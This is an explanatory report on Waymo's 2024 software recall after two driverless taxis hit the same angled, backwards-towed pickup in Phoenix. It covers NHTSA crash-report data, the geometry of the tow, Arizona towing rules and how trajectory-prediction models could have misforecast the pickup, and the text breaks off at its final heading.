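# Waymo's recall after two robotaxis hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023

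## What happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023?

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, about two minutes apart. Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. The tow truck did not stop after the first collision, and a second Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. No one was injured. Waymo said both collisions happened because its cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and it had new software on its whole fleet by 12 January 2024. In February it filed its first recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that oversees vehicle defects and recalls.

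Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area since 2020. In May 2023 it announced that it was doubling its service area there to 180 square miles, nearly four times the original size (Waymo, 2023). By December the service area covered more than 225 square miles, according to the company's year-end letter (Waymo, 2023). Anyone in that area could hail a car through Waymo's app or Uber's. Across all its cities, Waymo provided over 700,000 trips in the first eleven months of 2023.

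An automated driving system (ADS) drives a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. Waymo's ADS is "Level 4" on the engineering scale for driving automation. Within certain limits, it does all the driving and no human has to be ready to take over. Those limits, called the operational design domain, can include geography, time of day, weather and road type.

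Engineers commonly divide the work of an ADS into perception, motion prediction and planning. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the objects around the car, with the type, position, size and speed of each. Motion prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses that forecast to choose the car's path and speed. The cycle repeats many times a second. NHTSA's order distinguishes only between the technology that identifies, classifies and locates other road users and the algorithms that determine the vehicle's response.

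An ADS needs the forecast because a car cannot stop or swerve instantly. At 35 mph it covers about 51 feet every second, so its planned path has to avoid the places other vehicles will soon reach. An ADS can therefore detect a vehicle and still hit it if it wrongly predicts that the vehicle will move out of the way.

### How the collisions came to be on record

Waymo had to report the collisions to NHTSA under Standing General Order 2021-01, which binds only the companies it names. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency first issued the order in 2021 because its earlier sources of timely crash notices were limited and varied by manufacturer.

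The version in force in December 2023 had taken effect that May. It defined a crash broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage or injury. A company had to report a crash if its ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. NHTSA allowed one day if the crash led to a death or a trip to hospital for treatment, or if it involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It allowed five days if an air bag went off or any vehicle had to be towed from the scene. Companies had until the fifteenth of the following month to report all other ADS crashes.

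The company writes the crash report. NHTSA publishes it largely unchanged but removes personal information, which in practice includes the street address and the day of the month. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide that defines each field in the data, warns that entries may be incomplete or unverified.

The agency has since narrowed the order. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a minor ADS crash needs a monthly report only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS car struck another vehicle or object. Both Phoenix collisions would still need to be reported. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May 2026, keeps the order in that form while the agency prepares to write it into regulation.

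### The two collisions

The two public crash reports give the date of the collisions only as "December 2023". The exact date comes from two documents from February 2024, Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the defect notice that Waymo submitted to the agency. These documents and the crash reports clearly concern the same collisions, since all four describe a pickup being towed backwards and at an angle, and one of the crash reports mentions the other collision.

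Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7013*, on a website that reprints NHTSA's crash data in readable form, describes the earlier of the two collisions. A Waymo car, a 2021 Jaguar I-Pace, was heading south in the left of two southbound through lanes. To its left was a centre turn lane, which drivers going either way may enter to turn left but which is not for through traffic. The tow truck was driving straight along the turn lane, also southbound, pulling the pickup.

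The pickup slanted across the line between the lanes, apparently because the wheels at its trailing end pointed to one side. The tow truck was wholly in the turn lane, but the pickup was partly in the Waymo car's lane. The Waymo car approached from behind, continued straight, and hit the pickup with its front left. In its recall report, filed with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the tow truck "did not pull over or stop following this contact".

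Two minutes later, according to the times in the crash reports, a different Waymo car, also a 2021 I-Pace, hit the same pickup. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878* describes the tow truck heading east on a road with the same arrangement of lanes, still going straight along the turn lane, with the pickup still partly in the lane to its right. The Waymo car came up in that lane, and its front left made contact with the pickup as the vehicles approached a cross street. The simplest route from southbound to eastbound is a single left turn, though neither report describes one. At city speeds, the tow truck could have covered only a mile or two between the collisions. If it turned a corner on the way, the pickup was still at an angle afterward, which fits Waymo's description of the misalignment as persistent.

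| | Southbound collision | Eastbound collision |
|---|---|---|
| Report number | 30270-7013 | 30270-6878 |
| Time as filed, marked "PT" | 10:25 | 10:27 |
| Probable Arizona time | 11:25 | 11:27 |
| Speed of the Waymo car | 35 mph | 23 mph |
| Type of location | Street, not at an intersection | Intersection |
| Type of report | Monthly | Five-day |
| Month of filing | January 2024 | December 2023 |

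The weather was clear both times, and neither car had riders aboard. Both reports list the driver or operator as "None", which under NHTSA's definitions means that nobody, in the car or working remotely, was responsible for any part of the driving. Waymo also reported that each car was within its operational design domain, so by the company's own account, the collisions did not happen because the cars were operating outside the conditions they were designed for.

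Waymo reported the slower, eastbound collision within the five-day category because, in its words, "a vehicle involved was towed away as a result of the crash". No vehicle was towed away as a result of the faster, southbound collision, so Waymo reported it later, in the next monthly batch. The eastbound report, filed in December, also noted that another Waymo car had hit the same pickup shortly before.

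Waymo informed the Phoenix Police Department and the Arizona Department of Public Safety the same day. It discussed both collisions with NHTSA on 15 December.

### Conflicts and gaps in the record

Almost everything on record about that morning comes from Waymo, which wrote both crash reports, the recall report and the blog post that the press coverage drew on. Agreement among these accounts shows that Waymo's story is consistent, but doesn't independently confirm it. There is no statement from the tow truck's driver to compare it with.

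Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* for the motoring site The Drive, wrote that the tow truck "reportedly fled the scene". Waymo said only that the tow truck did not stop, and a driver who had not noticed a light knock to the towed pickup would not have stopped either.

In the recall report, Waymo applied the word "improperly" to the tow truck's use of the turn lane. In the blog post, Waymo described the pickup as "improperly towed" but did not explain what was wrong with the tow. Neither crash report contains the word. The eastbound report lists the Phoenix Police Department as the investigating agency, but none of these documents contains a police finding or a citation, so the judgement that the tow truck's driver was at fault is Waymo's.

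Phoenix is an hour ahead of the Pacific coast in December, so if "PT" is right, the collisions happened at 11:25 and 11:27 local time. But the data have a separate field for the time of the incident, which NHTSA defines as local time, and that field has the same 10:25 and 10:27. One of the two entries must be wrong. Waymo, whose head office is in California, probably worked in Pacific time in 2023 and copied the result into the local-time field. It also gave a Pacific time for a Phoenix collision in January 2023, in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-4880*, but was using Mountain time for the city by May 2025, as in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10751*. The one-hour difference does not affect the explanation of what caused the collisions.

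The reported times of the two crashes are two minutes apart, but Waymo wrote "several minutes" in both the eastbound crash report and the recall report, and "a few minutes" in the blog post. Because the times are in whole minutes, the actual gap could be anything from just over one minute to just under three, and even three minutes is short for "several". Either Waymo used the phrase loosely or one of the reported times is slightly wrong. The length of the gap matters somewhat because it was the only time anyone had to warn the second car.

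In its recall report, Waymo described both collisions as having "low relative speeds", which can be consistent with the 35 mph in the speed field. NHTSA defines that field as the speed of the reporting company's own vehicle at the time of the incident, while relative speed is the difference between that speed and the speed of the vehicle it hits. For example, if the pickup had been moving at 30 mph in the same direction, a car travelling at 35 mph would have hit it at a relative speed of 5 mph.

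That example is only an illustration, since Waymo has not given the tow truck's speed and NHTSA's form has no field for it. Both Waymo cars came up on the pickup from behind, so the tow truck was presumably going slower than 35 mph at the southbound collision and slower than 23 mph at the eastbound one, but outsiders cannot estimate its speed more precisely. The name of the "Precrash Speed" field suggests a reading from just before the impact, whereas its definition points to the impact itself. The two readings could differ a good deal if a car braked at the last moment. Waymo did not mention in either narrative whether its car braked.

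Waymo's blog post reports "minor vehicle damage" in both collisions, but Waymo filed a five-day report on the eastbound one only because a vehicle left on a tow truck. Waymo did not identify the vehicle, and under the order it could have been either one. However, the pickup was already being towed before it was hit, which is hardly "a result of the crash", so the more natural reading is that the Waymo car was towed away. NHTSA's form has separate fields for whether each vehicle was towed from the scene, so Waymo had to answer this when it filed.

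Even on that reading, the two statements could both be true. A human driver can often take a car home with a broken light and a dented wing, but a driverless car with a damaged front-left sensor may be unable to drive itself safely back to the depot. A tow is therefore weaker evidence of a hard impact when the car is driverless.

NHTSA redacted the street names, so nobody can look up the lane widths at either place from the public reports. Neither the blog post nor the filings include video. In its written accounts, Waymo did not state how far the pickup intruded into the lane or whether either car steered away. In the recall report, Waymo described a towed vehicle at a "persistent angle" to the vehicle pulling it, with a "significant steer angle" on its rearmost axle, meaning that the wheels there pointed well away from the line of the body. It did not give either angle in degrees.

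## How can a towed pickup travel at a steady angle?

Waymo reported to NHTSA that the pickup's rearmost axle had a "significant steer angle", which is the only physical explanation on record for the pickup's slant. The pickup was facing backwards, so its rearmost axle was the front axle, which steers.

Tow trucks often pull a vehicle this way with a wheel lift, a pivoting bar that holds two wheels off the road. The pickup's rear wheels were presumably on such a lift, while its front wheels rolled on the road, turned to one side. This is an inference, since Waymo did not describe the equipment, but the front wheels could push the pickup off line only if they were on the ground.

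When a car reverses with its steering wheel turned, its nose swings out to one side. The nose of a pickup towed backward on a wheel lift swings out in the same way if its front wheels are turned, but the tow truck keeps the pickup's tail on a straight line. The swing stops once the front wheels point straight down the road. The wheels then roll straight ahead while the body stays at an angle to them.

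### The geometry of the tow

Suppose the tow truck drives straight at speed v. Let L be the distance from the pivot on the tow truck to the pickup's axle on the ground. Let θ be the articulation angle between the pickup's body and the tow truck, and let d be the steer angle between the pickup's front wheels and its body. Both angles are measured in the same direction.

The pivot moves forward at speed v. The axle lies L cos θ behind the pivot and L sin θ to one side of it. If the body is also rotating, the axle has a forward speed of v + L sin θ · dθ/dt and a sideways speed of −L cos θ · dθ/dt. The wheels point at an angle θ + d to the road. If they roll without slipping sideways, the axle's velocity has no component at right angles to them:

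(v + L sin θ · dθ/dt) sin(θ + d) + L cos θ · dθ/dt · cos(θ + d) = 0

The two terms containing dθ/dt add up to L cos d · dθ/dt, which leaves

dθ/dt = −v sin(θ + d) / (L cos d)

*A predictive path-following controller for multi-steered articulated vehicles* (Ljungqvist and Axehill, 2019) gives a more general equation for chains of trailers with steerable wheels. It reduces to this one when the leading vehicle drives straight. The distance between the tow truck's rear axle and the pivot, which nobody has published, then drops out of the equation.

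With d = 0, the equation describes an ordinary trailer, and any angle left over from a bend shrinks towards zero. A trailer with L = 3.7 m that comes out of a bend at 30 degrees is at about 2 degrees after 10 m of straight road.

If the wheels are turned, the angle settles at θ = −d instead, so the body turns by the same amount as the wheels but in the opposite direction. According to the equation, θ moves back toward −d after a small disturbance, and the pickup returns to the same slant. The rotation also stops at a second angle, half a turn away, but that angle is unstable and would require the pickup to fold back through the tow truck.

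The final angle does not depend on speed, which affects only how soon the pickup reaches it. With L = 3.7 m and the wheels turned 30 degrees, a pickup that starts out straight behind the tow truck is within 1.4 degrees of its final angle after 10 m, which takes under a second at 25 mph. If the tow truck turned a corner between the two collisions, or a Waymo car knocked the pickup sideways, the pickup would return to its old angle within a few car lengths, as long as the wheels stayed turned by the same amount.

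The steer angle also accounts for Waymo's statement that the pickup was persistently "not tracking behind" the tow truck. The body sits at an angle d to the road, and the axle runs L sin d to one side of the tow truck's line. Every part of the pickup moves straight ahead at the tow truck's speed, even though its body points to one side.

The side on which the pickup stuck out also indicates which way its front wheels were turned. The pickup faced backwards, and its trailing nose reached into the lane on the right, which was on the pickup's own left. For the nose to settle there, the front wheels must have been turned to the pickup's own right.

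Real tyres slip a little. Ljungqvist and Axehill assume rolling without slip because they model low-speed manoeuvres. *Neural Distance-Guided Path Integral Control for Tractor-Trailer Navigation* (2026), which uses a similar model for farm vehicles, lists soft soil, uneven ground, tight manoeuvres and towing loads as sources of slip. The first three don't obviously apply to a pickup moving steadily along a city street. Once the pickup has settled at a steady angle, its wheels point the way it is going and need very little sideways grip. A steered car's two front wheels turn by slightly different angles, so d is best read as an average of the two.

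### How far would the pickup stick out?

Waymo has not published the steer angle or the pickup's dimensions, so the figures below are illustrative. They assume L = 3.7 m, about the wheelbase of a full-size crew-cab pickup, with another 0.9 m of body beyond the front axle. They also assume that the pickup is 2 m wide, each lane is 3.6 m wide, and the tow truck drives down the middle of the turn lane.

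At a steer angle of 30 degrees, the axle runs 3.7 × sin 30° = 1.85 m to one side of the tow truck's centreline. The outer front corner is further out, at 4.6 × sin 30° + 1 × cos 30° = 3.17 m. The lane line is 1.8 m from the centreline, so the corner reaches about 1.4 m into the next lane.

| Steer angle | Axle's distance from the tow truck's centreline | Outer corner's distance from the centreline | Reach into the next lane |
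|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.32 m | 1.40 m | None (0.40 m short of the line) |
| 15° | 0.96 m | 2.16 m | 0.36 m |
| 30° | 1.85 m | 3.17 m | 1.37 m |

With these dimensions, the pickup starts to cross the line at a steer angle of about 10 degrees. A car 2 m wide, roughly the width of a Waymo I-Pace, has 0.8 m between its side and the line when centered in its lane. It would clear the pickup by about 0.4 m at 15 degrees, but at 30 degrees the two would collide, with an overlap of nearly 0.6 m at the front left. Contact begins at about 21 degrees.

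That makes a steer angle above 20 degrees plausible for Phoenix, where both Waymo cars hit the pickup with their front left. The estimate is weak because a tow truck driving close to the right-hand line, or a Waymo car driving left of centre, could produce the same contact at a smaller angle.

### Why tow operators lock the steering

Towing a pickup backwards can be correct. Ford's *2022 MY Wrecker Towing Manual* (2022) advises operators, as a general rule, to keep the drive wheels off the ground. For a rear-wheel-drive pickup, that means lifting the rear and letting the front wheels roll.

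Ford then requires the operator to lock the steering wheel in place with an approved locking device, not the ignition lock. If the rear wheels are on the ground instead, Ford requires the steering wheel to be free to rotate.

Toyota's *If your vehicle needs to be towed* warns against towing from the rear with the engine switch off, because the ignition lock, the anti-theft lock on the steering column, is not strong enough to hold the front wheels straight. Toyota also calls for a dolly, a small wheeled frame, under the front wheels, so that all four of the vehicle's own wheels are off the road. For two-wheel-drive models, it warns that tyres left touching the road may lead to an accident through "a change in direction of the vehicle".

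A column lock can also fail by keeping the wheels at an angle. It locks the steering wherever it engages, so if someone parks a pickup with its wheels turned and takes out the key, they may stay turned for the whole tow.

Leaving the steering free is no safer when the vehicle travels backwards. Carmakers tilt the steering axis of the front wheels, an arrangement called caster, so the wheels tend to straighten as the car rolls forwards. When the car rolls backwards, the same tilt tends to push them further off centre until the steering reaches its stop. The pickup would then travel at close to the largest angle its steering allows.

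Either mechanism would produce a steady angle, and so would steering bent in an earlier crash. Waymo did not report which applied, or whether the tow operator had fitted a clamp.

A similar danger arises in driveaway-towaway operations, deliveries in which one truck may haul others with one end of each mounted on the vehicle ahead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *§ 393.71* (2015) requires a vehicle mounted this way to travel with its front end raised unless its steering is adequately locked straight ahead. The rule is for these deliveries, so it is only an analogy for an ordinary tow truck.

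A more general federal standard shows how unusual the Phoenix tow was. *§ 393.70 Coupling devices and towing methods, except for driveaway-towaway operations*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a towed vehicle's path to stay within 3 inches of the towing vehicle's path on either side on a straight, level, smooth road. With L = 3.7 m, a steer angle of 1.2 degrees would put the axle about 3 inches off line, and an angle of 30 degrees would put it about 73 inches off.

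It is less clear whether that standard applied to this tow truck. According to JSH's *Trucking Transport* (2025), a law firm's guide, Arizona has adopted federal motor carrier rules into state law, and they can apply to trips within a single state. But the 3-inch limit concerns how couplings are designed, built and installed and how the vehicles are built, and leaving the front wheels turned may not count as a fault in any of these. Waymo's filings don't show that any authority applied the rule to this tow.

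Local rules address the steering more directly. The Phoenix Police Department's *Tow Trucks and Towing* (2026) requires every tow truck "with collision recovery capabilities" to carry a steering wheel clamp, or an equivalent that locks a towed vehicle's steering straight. The order does not settle what the operator had to do in December 2023, because the department revised it in June 2026, two and a half years after the collisions, and the requirement applies only to carrying a clamp. It does show that clamps are standard equipment in the city's towing trade.

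### What was improper about the tow?

Waymo called both the tow and the driver's use of the turn lane improper. The lane use is easier to check against the law. The Arizona Legislature's *28-751. Required position and method of turning* prohibits driving in a two-way left-turn lane except when preparing for or making a left turn or a permitted U-turn. Lopez (2024), in *Asked and answered*, a column for the state's transport department, writes that the lane is "NOT a traffic lane or passing lane".

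If the tow truck was just driving along the lane, as Waymo reported, its driver broke this rule. The exception for drivers preparing to turn leaves some doubt, because the section does not say how close to the turn a driver must be. The driver may have been about to turn left towards the eastbound road at the first collision, and at the cross street at the second. But Waymo described the tow truck as going straight both times, and using the turn lane on two roads in a row looks more like a habit than preparing to turn twice.

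The pickup's position across two lanes raises another legal question. Section 28-729 of the Arizona Revised Statutes requires a person to drive "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane". In the illustrative case above, the tow truck and the pickup at 30 degrees take up more than 4 m of width, so they would not fit in a 3.6 m lane wherever the driver steered. The driver could have avoided this by straightening and clamping the wheels before setting off, or by using a dolly or a flatbed truck if the steering was jammed.

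The steering also provides the strongest support for Waymo's description of the tow as improper. If the front axle was on the road with a large steer angle, the wheels had not been secured straight ahead, as Ford and Toyota say they should be. That conclusion depends on Waymo's account of the axle, and the two companies' instructions may not have applied to the pickup, since Waymo did not name its make.

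Nothing suggests that the tow truck was going too fast. Ford's limits are 50 mph in general and 35 mph on rough pavement, and the truck was presumably below both. Arizona requires tail lights, stop lights and turn signals on the last vehicle in a tow, according to the Phoenix police order. A pickup facing backwards has its headlights at the rear of the tow, so the operator would have had to attach separate lights. Waymo did not report whether the pickup had them.

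## How did the driving software mispredict the pickup's motion?

The software probably forecast that the pickup would move left, out of the Waymo car's lane, but the pickup kept going straight, with part of its body still in that lane. The leftward forecast is an inference, because Waymo has said only that the software's forecast was wrong.

Waymo explained the error in one sentence of the blog post, attributing it to the "persistent orientation mismatch" of the pickup and the tow truck, meaning that the two kept pointing in different directions. The field for the cause of the defect in the recall report filed with NHTSA is marked "NR", for "not reported".

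Waymo also described the defect cautiously, writing that the software "may have incorrectly predicted" the motion of a vehicle towed in this way, and that a collision "may occur" if the towed vehicle is in the robotaxi's path. It did not give the direction of the error or say which part of the software caused it.

Waymo blamed its software's prediction of the pickup's motion, so the cars had presumably detected the pickup. They could still have misjudged a detail, such as which end was the front, and that mistake would have made the prediction wrong too.

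### How software forecasts a vehicle's path

Waymo's researchers have published several prediction models, but the company has not disclosed which of them, if any, its cars used in December 2023. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, that it is hard to tell which algorithms Waymo runs on the road. But the published models share most of their steps, so they show roughly how such a forecast is made.

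Motion prediction starts with perception software, which fits a box around each vehicle and follows the box from one moment to the next. *MultiPath++* (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021) describes a Waymo model that takes in each vehicle's position, velocity, heading, type and box size at a series of past moments. A plain box looks the same when turned around, so the software also has to work out which end is the front.

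The model also needs a map, because most drivers follow lanes. Waymo's *VectorNet*, an early example from 2020, breaks lane boundaries, crosswalks and the tracks of moving objects into short line segments, whereas earlier models had drawn the map as an image. A neural network relates the segments within each line, then the lines to each other. Waymo reported forecasts up to 18% better than those of a standard image network, with 29% of the parameters.

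Many of these models then re-center the scene on the vehicle whose path they are forecasting. Varadarajan and colleagues place that vehicle at the origin and rotate the scene so that the vehicle faces east. A left turn then looks the same on every street, which makes it easier to learn.

This step makes the forecast depend heavily on the heading. A car in ordinary traffic moves almost exactly in the direction it points. The Phoenix pickup's nose pointed backwards and to the right, so if its body was at 30 degrees to the road, it was moving at 150 degrees to its heading. If the software had mistaken the back for the front, the pickup would have seemed to move at 30 degrees to its heading. A model trained on ordinary traffic would have had few examples of either angle to learn from.

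Other drivers have choices, so the software forecasts several paths and gives each a probability. Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, built an earlier Waymo model around a fixed set of template paths, which they called anchors. They usually obtained the anchors by sorting recorded paths into clusters. For each vehicle, a neural network gives every anchor a probability, shifts it to suit the scene, and attaches an uncertainty to each point along it. The probability of a future path s, given what the model has observed (x), is

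p(s | x) = Σₖ π(aₖ | x) · Πₜ N(sₜ; aₖₜ + μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

Here π(aₖ | x) is the probability of anchor k, and aₖₜ is that anchor's position at time t. The network supplies the shift μₖₜ and the uncertainty Cₖₜ. N is the normal distribution, or bell curve.

Chai and colleagues trained the network to give a high probability to the paths vehicles had actually taken. In some of their datasets, a few kinds of path were so common that clustering produced many near-identical anchors. Very rare motions have little influence on a model trained this way.

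About three months before the Phoenix collisions, *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) presented a Waymo model that works without anchors. It builds a path one step at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. For each half second of the forecast, it picks one of 169 small changes to the vehicle's previous movement, including "no change", which repeats that movement. It also forecasts vehicles together, so one vehicle's path can depend on another's.

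Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues later trained larger versions of this design at Waymo (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Their models use five seconds of history to forecast the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once.

The planning software then uses the forecasts to rule out paths that would lead to a collision, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe. Chai and colleagues wanted probabilities so that the planner could calculate the risk of a collision at a given place and time.

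### The kinematic bicycle model

A plain neural network can forecast motions that no car could make. In *Imagining The Road Ahead* (Ścibior, Lioutas et al., 2021), a version of the model that could change each vehicle's position and heading freely sometimes produced cars "driving sideways or even spinning". *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen et al., 2019), from Uber's self-driving unit, found that 26% of the paths from an unconstrained network included a turn too tight for the vehicle.

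Engineers can prevent this by having the network forecast only steering and acceleration, then using fixed equations of motion to turn these into a path. Cui and colleagues used the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one. It assumes that both of these wheels roll without sliding sideways and that only the front one steers.

Let ψ be the vehicle's heading, v the speed of its centre and d the steer angle. Let l_f and l_r be the distances from the centre to the front and rear axles, and let β be the angle between the heading and the direction in which the centre is moving. Then

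tan β = l_r tan d / (l_f + l_r)

dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β)

dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = v sin β / l_r

The first equation gives β from the steering, and the next two move the centre in the resulting direction. The last gives the rate at which the body turns. The rear wheels do not steer, so the rear axle can only move along the line of the body. If the centre is moving sideways at v sin β, the body must be turning at a rate equal to that speed divided by the distance between the centre and the rear axle.

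The constraint helps in ordinary traffic. Cui and colleagues tested it on data from 240 hours of manual driving in several US cities. The share of predicted paths with impossible turns fell from 26% to zero, and the average error in heading six seconds ahead fell from 7.7 to 4.9 degrees. The error in position hardly changed, at 4.2 metres. In their own data, which covered about 36,000 vehicles at 11 locations, Ścibior and colleagues found that the bicycle model fitted the vehicles' movements almost perfectly.

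Cui and colleagues, citing earlier work, call the model "sufficient for modeling non-articulated vehicles" in normal driving, but a pickup on a tow truck is part of an articulated combination. The pickup's rear wheels were presumably on the lift, where they could not keep the rear axle moving along the line of the body. The pickup could therefore travel at a steady angle to its path without turning, as expected from the geometry of the tow.

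The bicycle model does not allow this. If the body is not turning, dψ/dt is zero, so β must also be zero and the vehicle must move along its own axis. If the pickup was travelling at 13 m/s (29 mph) with its body at 30 degrees to the road, and its centre was midway between axles 3.7 m apart, β would be 30 degrees and the equations would give a turn rate of about 200 degrees per second. The real pickup was not turning. Cui and colleagues also cap the steer angle at 45 degrees, which keeps β below 27 degrees for a vehicle of this shape, so their model could not have reproduced the pickup's motion even for an instant.

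A rule that improves the forecast for nearly every other vehicle can therefore exclude the path that this one took.

It is unknown whether Waymo's cars used a rule that vehicles move in the direction they face, but its researchers had tested one. Varadarajan and colleagues tried a version of MultiPath++ in which each vehicle's rear axle moves exactly along its heading, with a limit on how sharply the vehicle can turn. Its average error for the best of several predicted paths was 2.32 m, compared with 2.31 m for a version that forecast positions and headings directly. However, headings and positions were inconsistent in 9.9% of the direct version's paths, while they always agreed in the constrained version. They call that agreement "crucial in practice" when a real robot plans with the forecasts, and add that public benchmarks do not measure it.

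Waymo's engineers therefore had a reason to put the constraint in their cars, but this does not show that they did. The same researchers warned that the constrained model can be more sensitive to errors in the vehicle's measured state. If perception software got the pickup's heading wrong, such a model would have carried the error into every later point on the predicted path.

The assumption can also enter earlier, during tracking. Cui and colleagues used the bicycle equations in their tracking software and in the network that forecast vehicles' paths. Such a tracker models a vehicle as moving along its heading, so it may distort the measurements of one that does not.

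Even a model with no built-in rule could have made the same mistake, because nearly every vehicle in recorded traffic moves the way it points, and a network can learn that pattern. MotionLM, for example, could have forecast the pickup correctly by repeating its last movement. Whether it would have depends on how vehicles at that angle behaved in its training data, and most of them were probably changing lanes or turning.

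Researchers still build in such constraints. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) gave their network separate physical models for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. This slightly reduced accuracy but eliminated physically impossible paths from its forecasts. The researchers had found such paths in both the original network's forecasts and the recorded traffic. Many of the recorded ones were presumably tracking errors. But a vehicle towed at a steady angle would look much the same in the data, and a model that treats all such tracks as errors cannot learn from the real ones.

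### Four possible errors

Several mistaken assumptions could have produced a wrong forecast. The table compares four of them for a pickup moving at 13 m/s with its body at 30 degrees to the road. The other dimensions are the same illustrative ones used for the tow, so the pickup overlaps the Waymo car's path by nearly 0.6 m.

| Assumption about the pickup | Forecast | Time until it leaves the Waymo car's path |
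|---|---|---|
| It will move along its own axis | 13 m to the left after 2 s | 0.1 s |
| It will swing back into line like a trailer | At about 1° after 13 m, or 1 s | 0.1 s |
| It is independent of the tow truck | Depends on what else the software assumes | Unknown |
| It is oncoming | 11 m back and 6.5 m to the right after 1 s | 0.9 s |

The speed is a guess. It fits the southbound collision, in which the Waymo car was going 35 mph, but the tow truck was presumably going slower in the eastbound one. A lower speed would lengthen the times but not change the shape of the forecast paths.

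#### Along its own axis

The pickup's nose trailed to the right, so its tail pointed forwards and 30° to the left. A vehicle moving in that direction at 13 m/s would leave the Waymo car's path after about a tenth of a second and the lane after about two tenths. In two seconds it would travel 26 m and move 26 × sin 30° = 13 m to the left, which would take it across the turn lane and well into the oncoming traffic.

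The map would probably have kept the software from forecasting a path that far off the road, because the model expects drivers to follow lanes. But a less extreme forecast would have the same effect. Suppose the software expected a driver to steer right at once and straighten up. With a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a brisk turn, the vehicle would drift about 7.5 m to the left before it was parallel to the road. At 8 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, it would still drift 2.8 m, more than enough to leave the Waymo car's lane.

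The lane layout could also have contributed to the error. A vehicle that straddles the line beside a centre turn lane and points left is usually moving over to turn. If the software had mistaken the pickup's tail for its nose, the pickup would have appeared to be doing the same.

#### Back into line

Software that treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer would have expected it to straighten, as a trailer does after a bend. When the truck drives straight, the truck-and-trailer equation in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning in Dense Highway Traffic* (2023) reduces to the tow equation with a steer angle of zero. Its solution for the articulation angle θ is

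tan(θ/2) = tan(θ₀/2) · e^(−s/L)

where θ₀ is the starting angle and s the distance travelled. With θ₀ = 30° and L = 3.7 m, the angle after 13 m is 0.9 degrees, and the whole pickup is back inside the turn lane. It would be out of the Waymo car's path after only 1.3 m of travel and out of the lane after about 4 m.

The software could have made this error even without containing this equation. A network could have learned from recordings of trucks and trailers that such angles soon close.

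#### An independent vehicle

Chai and colleagues' model forecasts each vehicle's path separately. Seff and colleagues call separate forecasts "insufficient as inputs to a planning system" because they leave out how one vehicle's movement depends on another's. In Phoenix, the pickup's movement depended on the tow truck's because the two were physically joined. If the software had forecast the tow truck going straight and the pickup moving along its own axis, the forecast would have put their attachment points more than 13 m apart within two seconds. A model that accounted for the connection could have ruled out such a forecast.

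Unlike other traffic, the pickup also had no driver choosing its path. Varadarajan and colleagues note that a model can treat all road users other than the self-driving car as human, to a good approximation. For a towed vehicle, the relevant decisions are the tow truck driver's.

However, treating the pickup as independent does not by itself produce a wrong path. The simplest forecast, that a vehicle will keep its present speed and direction, would have been correct for this pickup. That rule is poor in general. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a network limited to constant speed and direction was off by 5.8 m after six seconds, compared with 4.2 m for the network with the bicycle model. Overlooking the tow could explain why the software did not correct the error, but some other assumption must have moved the forecast out of the lane.

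#### Reversing or oncoming

Although the pickup faced the Waymo car, the evidence poorly supports the idea that the software took it for an oncoming vehicle. If it had, it would have forecast the pickup moving in the direction of its nose, back along the road and diagonally across the Waymo car's lane. The pickup was moving away from the forecast position, so its tracked velocity would have contradicted the forecast at every moment.

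The car should also have braked if the software had predicted that the pickup was coming toward it. With the Waymo car traveling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the predicted closing speed would have been about 27 m/s. The pickup would have needed about 0.9 seconds to cross the car's path, so the planner would have detected a conflict whenever the gap was less than about 25 m. Because the real gap was closing at only 2.6 m/s, the planner would have kept detecting a conflict for around nine seconds before contact. But according to Waymo, the southbound car continued straight.

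If the software had instead detected that the pickup was moving backwards, it could have treated it as a reversing car. Reversing cars also move along their own axis, so the software would again have predicted a path to the left. It might also have predicted that the driver would soon stop, since people rarely reverse far along a main road, but a stopped vehicle partly in the lane would have been a reason to slow down.

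#### Which error fits best?

The two errors that fit best are predicting that the pickup would move along its own axis and predicting that it would swing back into line with the tow truck. In either forecast, the pickup leaves the Waymo car's lane almost at once, which would explain why the cars came up from behind and hit it with their front left. Neither error would have shown up in ordinary tows, because a pickup towed straight backwards is already in line with the tow truck and moves along its own axis.

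Waymo's emphasis on persistence slightly favors the trailer error, because persistence would matter a great deal if the software expected the angle to close. But the tow truck was driving straight, so the pickup's angle to the tow truck was the same as its angle to its own direction of travel, and Waymo's words would describe the other error almost as well.

Both could also have contributed, since the software forecasts several paths at once. It might have forecast one path where the pickup turned left and another where it fell in behind the tow truck, and neither would have left the pickup in the Waymo car's way.

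### Why the car could hit a pickup it had detected

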